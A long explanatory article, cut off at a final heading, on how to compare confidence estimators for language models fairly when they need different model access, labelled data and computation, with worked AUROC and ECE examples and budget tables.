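# How to compare confidence estimators for language models fairly when they need different access to the model

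## Confidence estimators and the access each one needs

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and the surrounding software picks one, until the answer ends. This process doesn't flag false answers, which often read as smoothly as true ones.

A confidence estimator is a procedure that gives each of a model's answers a score meant to rise with the answer's chance of being correct. A clinic, for example, could act on the high-scoring answers and send the rest to a person. The model that produces the answers is called the target model. Much of the research goes under the name "uncertainty quantification", where a high score means doubt, but flipping the sign turns an uncertainty score into a confidence score.

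Some confidence estimators use only the text that the target model returns. Others use its token probabilities, and some use its internal activations together with answers already labeled right or wrong. A ranking of estimators therefore reflects both the quality of each method and the model access and labeled data it uses, and a fair comparison has to separate these effects.

### Ranking and calibration

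A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever its exact values. It can also be calibrated, which means its values match accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.8 are right.

Suppose a model answers five questions and an estimator gives the answers scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70. The first, second and fourth answers are right and the other two are wrong.

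The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right answer scores higher in five of them and lower in the sixth, where it scores 0.80 and the wrong answer scores 0.85, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

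For calibration the usual measure is ECE, the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by their scores, takes the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{mean\ score}(b)\,\bigr|$$

With bins a tenth wide, the top bin holds 0.95 and 0.90. Both answers are right and the mean score is 0.925, which makes a gap of 0.075. The next bin holds 0.85 and 0.80, with one answer right out of two and a gap of 0.325. The last holds the wrong answer at 0.70, a gap of 0.70. Weighted by two fifths, two fifths and one fifth, the gaps come to an ECE of 0.30. (Five answers are far too few to estimate either quantity, and ECE also moves with the choice of bins, but the arithmetic is the same for five thousand.)

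An estimator can score perfectly on ECE or AUROC and still do badly on the other. One that gives all five answers a score of 0.6 has an ECE of zero, since three of the five are right, but an AUROC of 0.5, since it ranks no answer above another. One that gives every right answer 0.30 and every wrong answer 0.20 has a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.50. The second estimator is the better choice for discarding the worst tenth of the answers, but both would need further work before their scores were shown to a user.

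Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) give an example of realistic values in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They asked Gemma 3 27B, a model whose weights Google publishes, to state its confidence in its answers. They measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, which they call reasonably well calibrated. This AUROC means that in about 71 of every 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence.

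Expected calibration error (ECE) only makes sense for scores from 0 to 1, and many estimators produce something else, such as an entropy or a count. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to convert these scores. Rescaling maps them into the 0 to 1 range, but doesn't make them accurate as probabilities. Recalibration fits a map from raw scores to observed quality on held-out answers, for example by replacing each score with the average quality of its bin. Recalibration needs labels, so a recalibrated score may be well calibrated partly because of labeled answers that the raw score never used.

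### Five ways to score one answer

Take the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" and suppose the target model answers "1869", which is correct. A tempting wrong answer is 1859, the year the digging began. Each of the five main kinds of estimator treats this one answer differently. (The numbers below are invented for illustration.)

The most direct method is verbalized confidence. The evaluator asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes "90%" or a label such as "almost certain". The evaluator can ask in the original prompt, so that the model gives its answer and confidence together, or in a follow-up turn, which requires a second call. The method needs only text input and output, so it works on any model that follows instructions.

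Verbalized confidence may carry information that token probabilities lack, so a comparison should not treat it as an inferior substitute for a token-probability score. In tests on Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues found that the internal representations behind the stated confidence explained substantial variation in it that token probabilities did not. They read this as a sign of a richer evaluation of the answer. The finding covers a few open-weight models of modest size, and it does not show that stated confidence is more accurate than token probabilities.

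Sampling consistency assumes that a model will repeat an answer it has learned. The evaluator asks the model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and measures how much the answers agree. If seven of ten samples give 1869, two give 1859 and one gives 1871, the simplest score for "1869" is its share of the samples, 0.7.

For longer answers, an estimator needs a way to decide when two wordings agree. Vashurin and colleagues describe a common recipe that needs only text: the estimator collects K answers, fills a K-by-K table with the similarity of every pair, and condenses the table into one number. The similarity can be word overlap or the output of a natural language inference model, a helper model that judges whether one sentence implies another. One way to condense the table is to count the groups of answers with the same meaning. The Suez example has three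 such groups, and a higher count indicates more doubt.

Semantic entropy is the best-known refinement. It too groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "1869" and "It opened in 1869" fall into one cluster, and then computes the entropy of the distribution over clusters:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{c'}\sum_{y \in c'} P(y \mid x)}$$

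Here *x* is the question, *c* runs over the clusters, *y* runs over the distinct answers in the sample, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to an answer. Entropy is zero when every sample means the same thing and grows as their meanings vary more, so its negative can serve as a confidence score. This version needs token probabilities. A text-only version replaces *p*(*c* | *x*) with the share of samples in each cluster. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.80 with natural logarithms, compared with 2.30 if all ten answers had differed in meaning. Because the two versions have the same name, readers of a results table can easily miss that they need different access.

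A token score needs no extra samples at all. It uses the probabilities that the model computed while writing the answer. For an answer *y* of *L* tokens, the sequence probability is the product

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

where each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. If the model writes "1869" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.72. The product shrinks with every token, so long answers look doubtful merely for being long: eight tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.66, although the model was surer of every one of them. The length-normalized form takes the geometric mean,

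$$P(y \mid x)^{1/L} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\Bigr)$$

which gives 0.85 for the short answer and 0.95 for the long one. (Its reciprocal is the perplexity, another common name in results tables.) Neither form removes a deeper trouble, which is that the probabilities also reflect hesitation over wording. A model torn between "1869" and "In 1869" gets a lower score for either, though it has no doubt about the year.

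To compute P(True), the evaluator shows the model the question and its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probability that the first token of the reply is "True". *LM-Polygraph* (2023), the first paper on the software behind Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, notes that this requires a second run of the model, which is usually faster than the first but still adds considerable computation. An evaluator who sees only text can approximate the probability by asking for the verdict many times and counting how often the model answers "True", and Vashurin and colleagues list a black-box P(True) beside the original.

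The fifth kind, the hidden-state probe, looks inside. While a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes one such list *h*, for instance the one at the last token of "1869", and returns a probability of correctness. In its simplest form it is a logistic regression,

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

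where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights *w* and the offset *b* come from training on many earlier answers with labels of right or wrong. The probe therefore needs two things that the other four methods can do without: the model's internals, and labelled data.

There is some evidence that hidden states contain a usable signal. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues took the hidden state at the line break just after an answer from a case of low stated confidence and transplanted it into a case of high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The hidden state at that position therefore already contains some information about confidence before the model writes any number. A probe may not be able to predict correctness well from this information, since stated confidence and correctness are different targets.

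| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | A request for a number or label | A stated probability or label | Text | None |
| Sampling consistency | Several sampled answers | Agreement, number of clusters, or entropy | Text; token probabilities for the original semantic entropy | None |
| Token score | The answer's token probabilities | Sequence probability or its length-normalized form | Token probabilities | None |
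| P(True) | Question, answer, true-or-false prompt | Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | None |
| Hidden-state probe | Activations at chosen tokens | Predicted probability of correctness | Hidden states | Needed for training |

### Three levels of access

Published tables usually group methods into fewer access levels than there are kinds of access. Vashurin and colleagues use two levels, white-box for methods that need token probabilities, internal layer outputs or the model itself, and black-box for methods that need only the generated text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in its survey. Other authors call methods that need only token probabilities "grey-box" and keep "white-box" for those that read the model's internals.

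Dividing methods into white-box and black-box hides large differences in the access that white-box methods need. Vashurin and colleagues classify nineteen rows of their table as white-box, and fifteen of these need only token probabilities from inside the model. The other four use embeddings, which are internal representations of the input, and also need training data. If white-box methods beat black-box ones, the advantage could therefore come entirely from sequence probability, which a provider can return with the answer, or entirely from methods that require having the weights, and anyone choosing a method needs to know which.

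Access to the target model can be divided into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sees only the text the model returns. With logit access, the evaluator also sees token probabilities, which the model computes from raw values called logits. With white-box access, the evaluator can also read the hidden states, which normally requires having the weights. Each level includes the ones before it.

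Interfaces with logit access differ in how many token probabilities they return at each position, and estimators differ in how many they need. Sequence probability needs only the probability of each token the model wrote. P(True) may need more, because when the model writes "False", the evaluator still needs the probability of "True", which is available only if the interface also returns alternative tokens. Methods that compute the entropy at each position need the whole distribution over the vocabulary, and a short list of top candidates gives only an approximation.

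### What commercial interfaces returned in late 2026

For the leading commercial models, logit access was mostly unavailable by the end of 2026, at least from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI made access to token log-probabilities depend on reasoning, the text that many recent models generate and work through before they answer. *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, its near-equal, do not offer "none", so under this rule they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so logit access remains possible for them with reasoning switched off. An evaluator of Terra can therefore have the token probabilities or the reasoning but not both, and Terra without reasoning is arguably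 a different target model from Terra with it.

The available evidence on how many alternatives each model returns per position comes from users and concerns older models. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers report that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives in one round of tests, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed with a server error at two or more. In a later post, a user reports that GPT-5.4 worked with twenty, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini gave the same error. The request printed in that post sets reasoning effort to "none". These are individual trials and may reflect temporary faults, but they suggest that an evaluator should check what an interface returns before building a method on it.

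Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. As of 24 November 2026, the layer ignored both log-probability parameters and always left the corresponding response field empty, for every model, with or without reasoning. The page does not cover Anthropic's native interface.

Google made log-probabilities available for Gemini models, then removed them from newer ones. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. An undated reference page for the programming library LangChain gives the permitted number of candidates for Google models as 1 to 20 per position. In a post on Google's forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported an error message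 that log-probabilities are not supported for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which had returned them until that day. A second user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that both of those models lacked log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. The reply, online by 26 August 2026, was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one is consistent with the errors both users met.

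Providers restrict even black-box access. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns exactly one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. It also limits temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. On Claude 4.7 and later models, it rejects values below 1 and caps higher values at 1. OpenAI tells developers to leave temperature out whenever reasoning is on. Sampling consistency still works under these rules, but the provider fixes the randomness, so an evaluator cannot match it across companies.

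Kumaran and colleagues describe most deployed models as black boxes that do not expose token probabilities, which matches what these three companies offer for their newest models. Running all five kinds of estimator on one target model therefore requires an open-weight model, where whoever runs the weights has all three levels of access. Results from such a model may not carry over to a commercial one.

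### Access, labels and cost vary together

Suppose a hidden-state probe beats verbalized confidence by eight points of AUROC on some set of questions. The probe used the model's hidden states, perhaps two thousand labelled answers, and a training run, while verbalized confidence used one extra line in a prompt. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The evaluator might have narrowed it by using the same labels to search for a better prompt, or the same computation to draw ten samples per question.

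Published ratings don't settle how much compute each method needs, because authors rate the same method differently. Vashurin and colleagues rate the compute needed for semantic entropy as high and for P(True) as medium, while Ou and colleagues rate them as medium and low. Some of their ratings are at opposite ends of the scale. Vashurin and colleagues rate lexical similarity, which measures word overlap between sampled answers, as high, and Ou and colleagues rate it as low. HUQ is a hybrid method that combines token probabilities with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. Vashurin and colleagues rate it as low, and Ou and colleagues rate it as high. The HUQ ratings probably differ because Vashurin and colleagues count the work done for each new answer and list training data in a separate column, while Ou and colleagues class HUQ as needing full training and include that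 in their rating. Their ratings of a probe would differ in the same way, because a probe has to be trained but then takes almost no compute to run.

An evaluator also cannot simply vary one resource and hold the others fixed. A probe cannot be trained on hidden states without labels. Black-box methods can use labels too, but for other purposes, such as recalibration or choosing a prompt. More compute does not improve a token score unless someone changes the method, for instance by adding samples, which makes it a different estimator.

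## Setting equal budgets for access, labels and computation

Before running anything, an evaluator can fill in a five-line budget sheet for each method, listing what the method may use. The last column below shows invented entries for sampling consistency with ten samples of a 300-token answer.

| Line | What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Text, token probabilities (with the number of alternatives per position) or hidden states | Text |
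| Labelled answers | How many, and their use: training, recalibration, choosing a prompt or threshold | None |
| Target model | Extra calls per question, tokens read, tokens written | 10 calls, 2,000 tokens read, 3,000 written |
| Helper models | Entailment model, judge, embedding model or substitute model, with its size and workload | One entailment model, up to 90 comparisons |
| Tuning | Prompts or settings tried, and the data used to choose among them | None; temperature set to 1 in advance |

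The closest precedent is a table by Vashurin and colleagues that lists compute, memory and the need for training data for each method in their benchmark. It has no column for helper models or tuning. For example, it lists semantic entropy's memory use as "low", although the method usually relies on a natural language inference model to group the sampled answers.

A budget should list tokens read and tokens written separately, because a model reads a known text in one pass but writes one token at a time. Suppose a question takes 200 tokens and the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer. Asking for a stated confidence in the same reply adds perhaps ten written tokens, while ten fresh samples add about 10,000. P(True) makes the model read the question and answer again but needs only one written token. Counting only calls would hide most of these differences.

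Labels are easy to overlook when a method involves no training. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, describe a way to check the tool calls of AI agents, meaning the commands an agent sends to other software. They call it training-free, since nobody fits any weights. For some kinds of call, however, one of their scores runs backwards and is higher for wrong calls than for right ones. They warn that users must set its direction on held-out labels for each kind of task. That may take few labels, but the sheet should show them. (The labels used to grade the final test go on nobody's sheet, because no method may learn from them.)

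Tuning can distort a comparison just as much. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models were right. They compared these classifiers with APRICOT, an earlier method that trains a neural network on embeddings of the question and answer. APRICOT ran with its default settings and scored AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.54, about what guessing would give. Mbacke and colleagues accept that tuning would probably have helped APRICOT, but defend the comparison by arguing that their own method needs none. However, their procedure automatically picks each classifier's settings by cross-validation and keeps whichever of two classifiers has the better AUROC. This is still tuning on labels, so the low scores are weak evidence of how good APRICOT could be.

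Researchers disagree on whether a method should get labels. Mbacke and colleagues argue that anyone who deploys a model seriously has already tested it on labelled data, so no extra labelling is needed. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) study agents that carry out long tasks in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, and rule out labels because labelled runs are expensive to collect and become outdated when the agent or its tools change. Both positions are reasonable in their settings, since a short factual answer is much easier to check than a long coding run. An evaluator can serve both kinds of user by reporting results with and without labels.

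### Three questions and their tables

"Which estimator is best?" can mean several things, and a company that rents a closed model wants the best method for the access it has. To find that method, the evaluator gives every method the same labels and the same allowance of calls, and reports one column of results per access level. Each column also includes the methods that need less access than its level allows. The AUROCs in this example are invented.

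| Method | Text-only user | User with token probabilities | User with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Classifier trained on text features | **0.78** | **0.78** | 0.78 |
| P(True) | – | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Hidden-state probe | – | – | **0.82** |

The user reads down one column. In this example, someone with token probabilities should still choose the text classifier, which readers could easily miss in a table grouped by method type. King and colleagues designed their study for one such column, where estimators may read only the text of one completed run and may not rerun the agent or use labelled runs.

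Someone deciding whether to pay for token probabilities, or whether auditors need a model's weights, needs to know how much the extra access improves confidence estimates. A table can show this if each row compares two access levels and keeps everything else on the budget sheet the same. Zhao and colleagues ran a test close to this design. They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, judge the same tool calls in two ways, neither of which involved training. In one, the model wrote a confidence from 0 to 100. In the other, they asked it whether the call was correct and read the probability it gave to "yes". Reading the probability raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets and by 0.02 on the sixth. Because both methods used the same model, a difference in ability cannot explain the gain. However, the model was judging other models' actions, and the gain may differ when a model scores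 its own answers.

A user who can spend a fixed sum per question wants the best method for that sum, so the table needs a row for each level of spending. It should also state the label budget, because the effect of labels can depend on spending. Figures from Mbacke and colleagues show how strong this dependence can be. They tested three GPT-4.1 models on four question-answering datasets, for twelve combinations. The entries below are simple averages of their published AUROCs.

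| Responses per question | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 (verbalized confidence) | 0.73 (classifier using verbalized confidence and results on similar questions) |
| 21 | 0.71 (best of three scores based on the spread of meanings) | 0.79 (classifier that also uses those scores) |

Without labels, the twenty extra responses did not improve AUROC on average. They helped on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where AUROC for the largest model was 0.77 against 0.63 for its stated confidence. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they did much worse, at 0.65 against 0.90. Picking the better score for each combination would give an average of 0.76, but a user would need labels to know which one to pick. With a trained classifier, the extra responses raised AUROC by about 0.06. Whether sampling appears worth the money here therefore depends on whether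 the evaluator tests it with labels.

### Why a trained probe should not face an untrained prompt

When a trained probe beats a plain request for a confidence, the gap mixes the effect of access with the effect of labels. To tell them apart, the evaluator can fill in a table with two rows and two columns. The rows separate text-only inputs from internal ones, and the columns separate methods without labels from methods with them. These AUROCs are again invented:

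| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Internal inputs | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The probe scores 0.82, and the plain prompt scores 0.70. A classifier that uses the same labels but sees only text scores 0.78, so 0.08 of the 0.12 gap comes from the labels and 0.04 from access to the hidden states. Without the text classifier, an evaluator might have credited the hidden states with the full 0.12, three times their real contribution.

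This split depends slightly on the order in which the evaluator adds the resources. If access comes first, the internal inputs add 0.03 and the labels then add 0.09. In this example, labels and access each add slightly more when the other is already present, so no single split is correct, and publishing all four numbers is safer. Access adds 0.04 for a user who already has labels and 0.03 for one who has none.

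Probes need training, so they don't fit the cell for internal inputs and no labels, but other methods do. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs no labels. It samples several responses from a model that handles images or sound as well as text, and reads the hidden state at the final token of each response. Its score rises when these states point in many different directions and when the model gave its own responses low probability. On five image-question datasets, it averaged an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy.

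The other lines of the sheet should also match across the four cells. Both classifiers in the right-hand column should train on the same labelled answers and get the same amount of tuning. Computation is harder to match, because a probe reads hidden states that the model produced anyway, while a text classifier may need many extra responses as input. In that case, it helps to report two text classifiers, one that uses little computation and one that uses more. The first can even be a classifier that sees only the question. Comparing a probe with it also tests whether the probe has learned more than which questions are hard.

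### A supervised method that needs only text

Comparisons often include no estimator that uses labels but needs only the model's text, although a good candidate has existed since 2024. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025), Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on features computed from a model's text.

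Their method checks how easily a model's answer changes. It draws several responses to the original prompt, and then several more after each of four changes that should leave the meaning intact:

- translating the text into French and back to get a paraphrase,
- reordering sentences that contain names,
- repeating one of those sentences,
- deleting common words such as "the" and "are".

For each of these five sets of responses, the method counts how many different meanings appear and measures the average word overlap between responses. For answers of at least two sentences, it also uses an entailment model to estimate the chance that one part contradicts another. The logistic regression combines these features into a probability that the answer is right.

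For each combination of model and dataset, Pedapati and colleagues trained on 1,000 labelled examples and tested on the rest. They tried four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, on four question-answering datasets. The method had a higher AUROC than all seven unsupervised text-only baselines in all sixteen combinations. Its lead over the best baseline averaged about 0.07 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. For GPT-4, where the baselines were strong, the lead averaged about 0.035. The results were weaker on summaries. With BART, a small summarization model, the classifier scored 0.57 on both datasets, slightly below simple word overlap, which scored 0.60 and 0.59.

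The method can use 25 responses per question, five for each of five prompts, so its lead might have come from extra computation. Pedapati and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of queries for every method. No baseline's AUROC changed by more than 0.01, so the method kept its lead.

They also varied the number of labels. Going from 1,000 training examples to 250 lowered AUROC by about 0.03 on average over the sixteen question-answering combinations. Even with 250, the classifier beat the best baseline in thirteen combinations, tied in two and lost in one. Labels can also come from another model's answers. On TriviaQA, a classifier trained on Llama's answers reached an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, close to the 0.96 of one trained on GPT-4's own. On CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, the Llama classifier reached only 0.79 on Flan-UL2's answers, compared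 with 0.87 for Flan-UL2's own classifier. Labels from another model's answers belong on the label line too, with the name of that model.

The 0.07 lead may not be due to labels alone, because the classifier also had features from the altered prompts, which the baselines lacked. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could average the same features without training and see how much of the lead remained. The unsupervised baselines may also have used some labels, since Pedapati and colleagues took the figure of 1,000 examples from earlier work that had used that many to tune hyperparameters.

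Labels appear to add less to the single-response classifier from Mbacke and colleagues. It combines the model's stated confidence with the correctness of the twenty most similar questions in a labelled collection, and it averaged only about 0.015 above stated confidence alone. So the value of labels for text-only methods depends heavily on the features those methods use. The probe should be compared with the best available text classifier, given either the same budget as the probe or a different one that is openly stated.

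### More access cannot hurt the best estimator, but it can hurt a real one

A user who can see a model's hidden states can ignore them and do whatever a text-only user would do, so the best possible result with more access is at least as good as the best possible result with less.

This can be made exact. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *T* be everything a text-only user observes, and *H* everything a user with hidden states observes, which includes *T*. Each user's ideal estimator is the true probability of a right answer given what that user observes:

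$$f_T = P(Y=1 \mid T), \qquad f_H = P(Y=1 \mid H)$$

If the evaluator measures error by the mean squared difference between score and outcome, the ideal estimators differ by

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f_T)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f_H)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_H-f_T)^2\bigr] \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the value of access. It is zero only if the hidden states never change the probability, and it grows as they change it more. Access also cannot lower the best achievable AUROC, because ranking answers by *f*<sub>H</sub> gives the highest AUROC of any score computed from *H*, and any score computed from *T* can also be computed from *H*.

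No one has the ideal estimator, however. A real one has to learn from a limited number of labels, and this adds a second term to its error:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-\hat f_H)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-f_H)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f_H-f_H)^2\bigr]$$

The last term is the learning error, which tends to be larger when the estimator has more input features to learn from. Suppose hidden states lower the ideal error from 0.18 to 0.17, and with 200 labels the learning error is 0.01 for the text classifier and 0.03 for the probe (all invented figures). The text classifier's total error is then 0.19 and the probe's is 0.20, so the probe does worse despite having more access.

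Overfitting is a serious problem when the inputs are high-dimensional. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the evaluator has 500 labelled answers, a logistic regression can almost always fit all 500 labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Standard precautions reduce overfitting but don't eliminate it.

Extra inputs also gave little benefit in both studies of text-only classifiers. Pedapati and colleagues gave their logistic regression up to 256 tokens of the prompt as extra features. The gains were minimal and performance sometimes fell, which they attributed to possible overfitting. Mbacke and colleagues added embeddings of the questions and saw no consistent improvement. Neither experiment used the target model's hidden states, but here too the extra inputs could not have hurt an ideal estimator.

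When a probe loses to a text-only method, the hidden states may still contain useful information that this probe didn't learn to use with that many labels. Repeating the test with two or four times as many labels will often show whether the probe was still improving. The evaluator should also check whether the probe's inputs included everything the text-only method used. A probe that reads one hidden state doesn't see ten other sampled answers, even though its user could have drawn them. To estimate how much access to the hidden states helps, the evaluator should give the white-box classifier the text features as well.

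### Samples as a replacement for token probabilities

Computation can partly make up for missing logit access. If a model gives the answer "1869" with probability *p*, and a user draws *k* independent samples, the share of samples that say "1869" is an unbiased estimate of *p*. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

At *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with *k* = 10 samples, 0.08 with 40 and 0.05 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. A user with token probabilities gets the exact value of *p* from a single response.

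An error of 0.16 is large for ranking answers. If the model's probabilities on two questions are 0.6 and 0.5, and each is estimated from ten samples, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.22. This is more than twice the true difference, so the estimates will often rank the two answers in the wrong order.

The standard error shrinks near certainty, but many answers then tie because all their samples agree. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.99 will repeat it in all ten samples about 90% of the time, and one that gives it with probability 0.95 will do so about 60% of the time. Token probabilities would separate these answers. In an extreme case reported by Zhao and colleagues, two closed models from one family repeated the same tool call in 94 to 96% of resamples, and agreement over five samples reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. For two open-weight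 models with more varied output, it reached 0.76 to 0.81.

The replacement works best for short answers. A paragraph may have a probability of one in a million, so it will almost never recur word for word, and the user has to group samples by meaning instead. Each group's share of the samples estimates the probability of that meaning, which is arguably closer to what a confidence estimator should measure than the probability of one wording.

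An answer's share of the samples estimates its probability under the model only if the temperature is 1 and no rule cuts off unlikely tokens. Lower temperatures make common answers more common, so their share overstates their probability. Anthropic's compatibility layer fixes the temperature at 1 for recent Claude models.

Models that reason before answering complicate the comparison, because the token probabilities of the final answer depend on the reasoning that precedes it. After a thousand tokens that lead to "1869", the model may write "1869" with probability 0.99, even though another run would have reached 1859. Fresh samples repeat the reasoning too, so they capture this uncertainty. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between uncertainty about a question and uncertainty about an answer reached by one line of reasoning. For a reasoning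 model, sampling may therefore provide information that a single response's token probabilities do not.

Sampling a verdict many times, as in the black-box version of P(True), doesn't always help. King and colleagues had an open-weight model give ten true-or-false verdicts, with reasoning, on whether an agent had completed its task. The share of "true" verdicts had AUROCs of 0.54, 0.62 and 0.60 on three benchmarks. Asking the same model once for a numerical confidence gave 0.66, 0.60 and 0.65, so using ten times as many calls did slightly better on one benchmark and worse on the other two.

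### Substitute models

A user who can't see a closed model's token probabilities can use an open-weight model's instead. The user gives that model the question and the closed model's answer, then computes a token score or P(True) from the open-weight model's probabilities. The open-weight model goes on the helper-model line of the budget sheet. The access line remains "text", because the user learns nothing about the closed model's own probabilities.

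The entry should give the substitute's size, how many tokens it reads, and whether the method uses its probabilities or its hidden states. The substitute may add little computing time because it only reads existing text, but the user still has to host a second model. Zhao and colleagues measured a median of 123 to 159 milliseconds per tool call for a 14-billion-parameter substitute on one graphics processor.

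*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) compared GPT-4's stated confidence with substitute confidence scores from an open model on twelve question-answering datasets. The substitute scores did better on nine. Averaged over all twelve, stated confidence reached 80.5 on the paper's measure, and a combination of the two reached 84.6. This measure is not AUROC. A random score would get about 73 on it, so stated confidence was much weaker than 80.5 suggests.

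Lau and colleagues measured the effect of reading a substitute model's internals instead of the target's, using a target whose weights they had. Their score had an AUROC of 0.876 with the target's own internals and 0.840 to 0.875 with substitutes of other sizes and families, a loss of at most 0.036. Calibration worsened more when the two models differed a lot, but a small labelled set largely repaired it. Their method still draws several responses from the target, so its budget includes calls to the target as well as the use of the substitute.

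For single tool calls, Zhao and colleagues report positive but uneven results. Across five datasets, a smaller open model's verdict had an AUROC 0.022 higher than the closed agent's stated confidence (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). The gap was much larger on hard programming problems, at 0.825 against 0.598, but that test had only 139 solutions and used a larger substitute model. On one widely used tool-calling benchmark, the verdict only matched the stated confidence of three other agents.

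King and colleagues obtained much worse results on whole tasks. They computed the length-normalized probability of an agent's final action under a 27-billion-parameter open model. This score's AUROC was 0.47 on software problems, 0.61 on office workflows and 0.46 on a benchmark of long tasks, so it was no better than guessing on two of the three. Its calibration on the software problems looked good, with an ECE of 0.10, because nearly all the scores were close to the average success rate. The results probably differ from those of Zhao and colleagues because one final action is weak evidence of whether dozens of earlier steps went well. A substitute model also needs the agent's exact input at each step. King and colleagues did not test the method on two other agent systems because they would have had to reconstruct that input.

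This makes results based on calibration alone hard to judge. Li and colleagues use two substitutes from the same family and count the tokens in a line of reasoning where the substitutes' predictions strongly disagree. More disagreements mean lower confidence. On mathematics problems answered by DeepSeek-V3.2, treated as a black box, this method had a mean ECE of 14 to 16%, compared with 32 to 40% for stated confidence. That is a large improvement in calibration, but the evaluator also needs the AUROC. Li and colleagues also choose the threshold for "strongly disagree" on a small validation set for each model family, which belongs on the tuning line.

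A fair test of a helper model as a substitute for the target includes a version in which the helper states its confidence in words. Without that version, the evaluator can't tell whether a gain comes from the helper's token probabilities or from having a second, perhaps more capable, model check the answer. The evaluator can also measure how closely the helper agrees with the target before relying on it. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that it treats as closed, using the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds across prompts. This measure requires some token probabilities from the target, so for a fully closed model the evaluator can only run the check on an open one and hope that the agreement carries over.

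## Scoring the same answer in the same prompt

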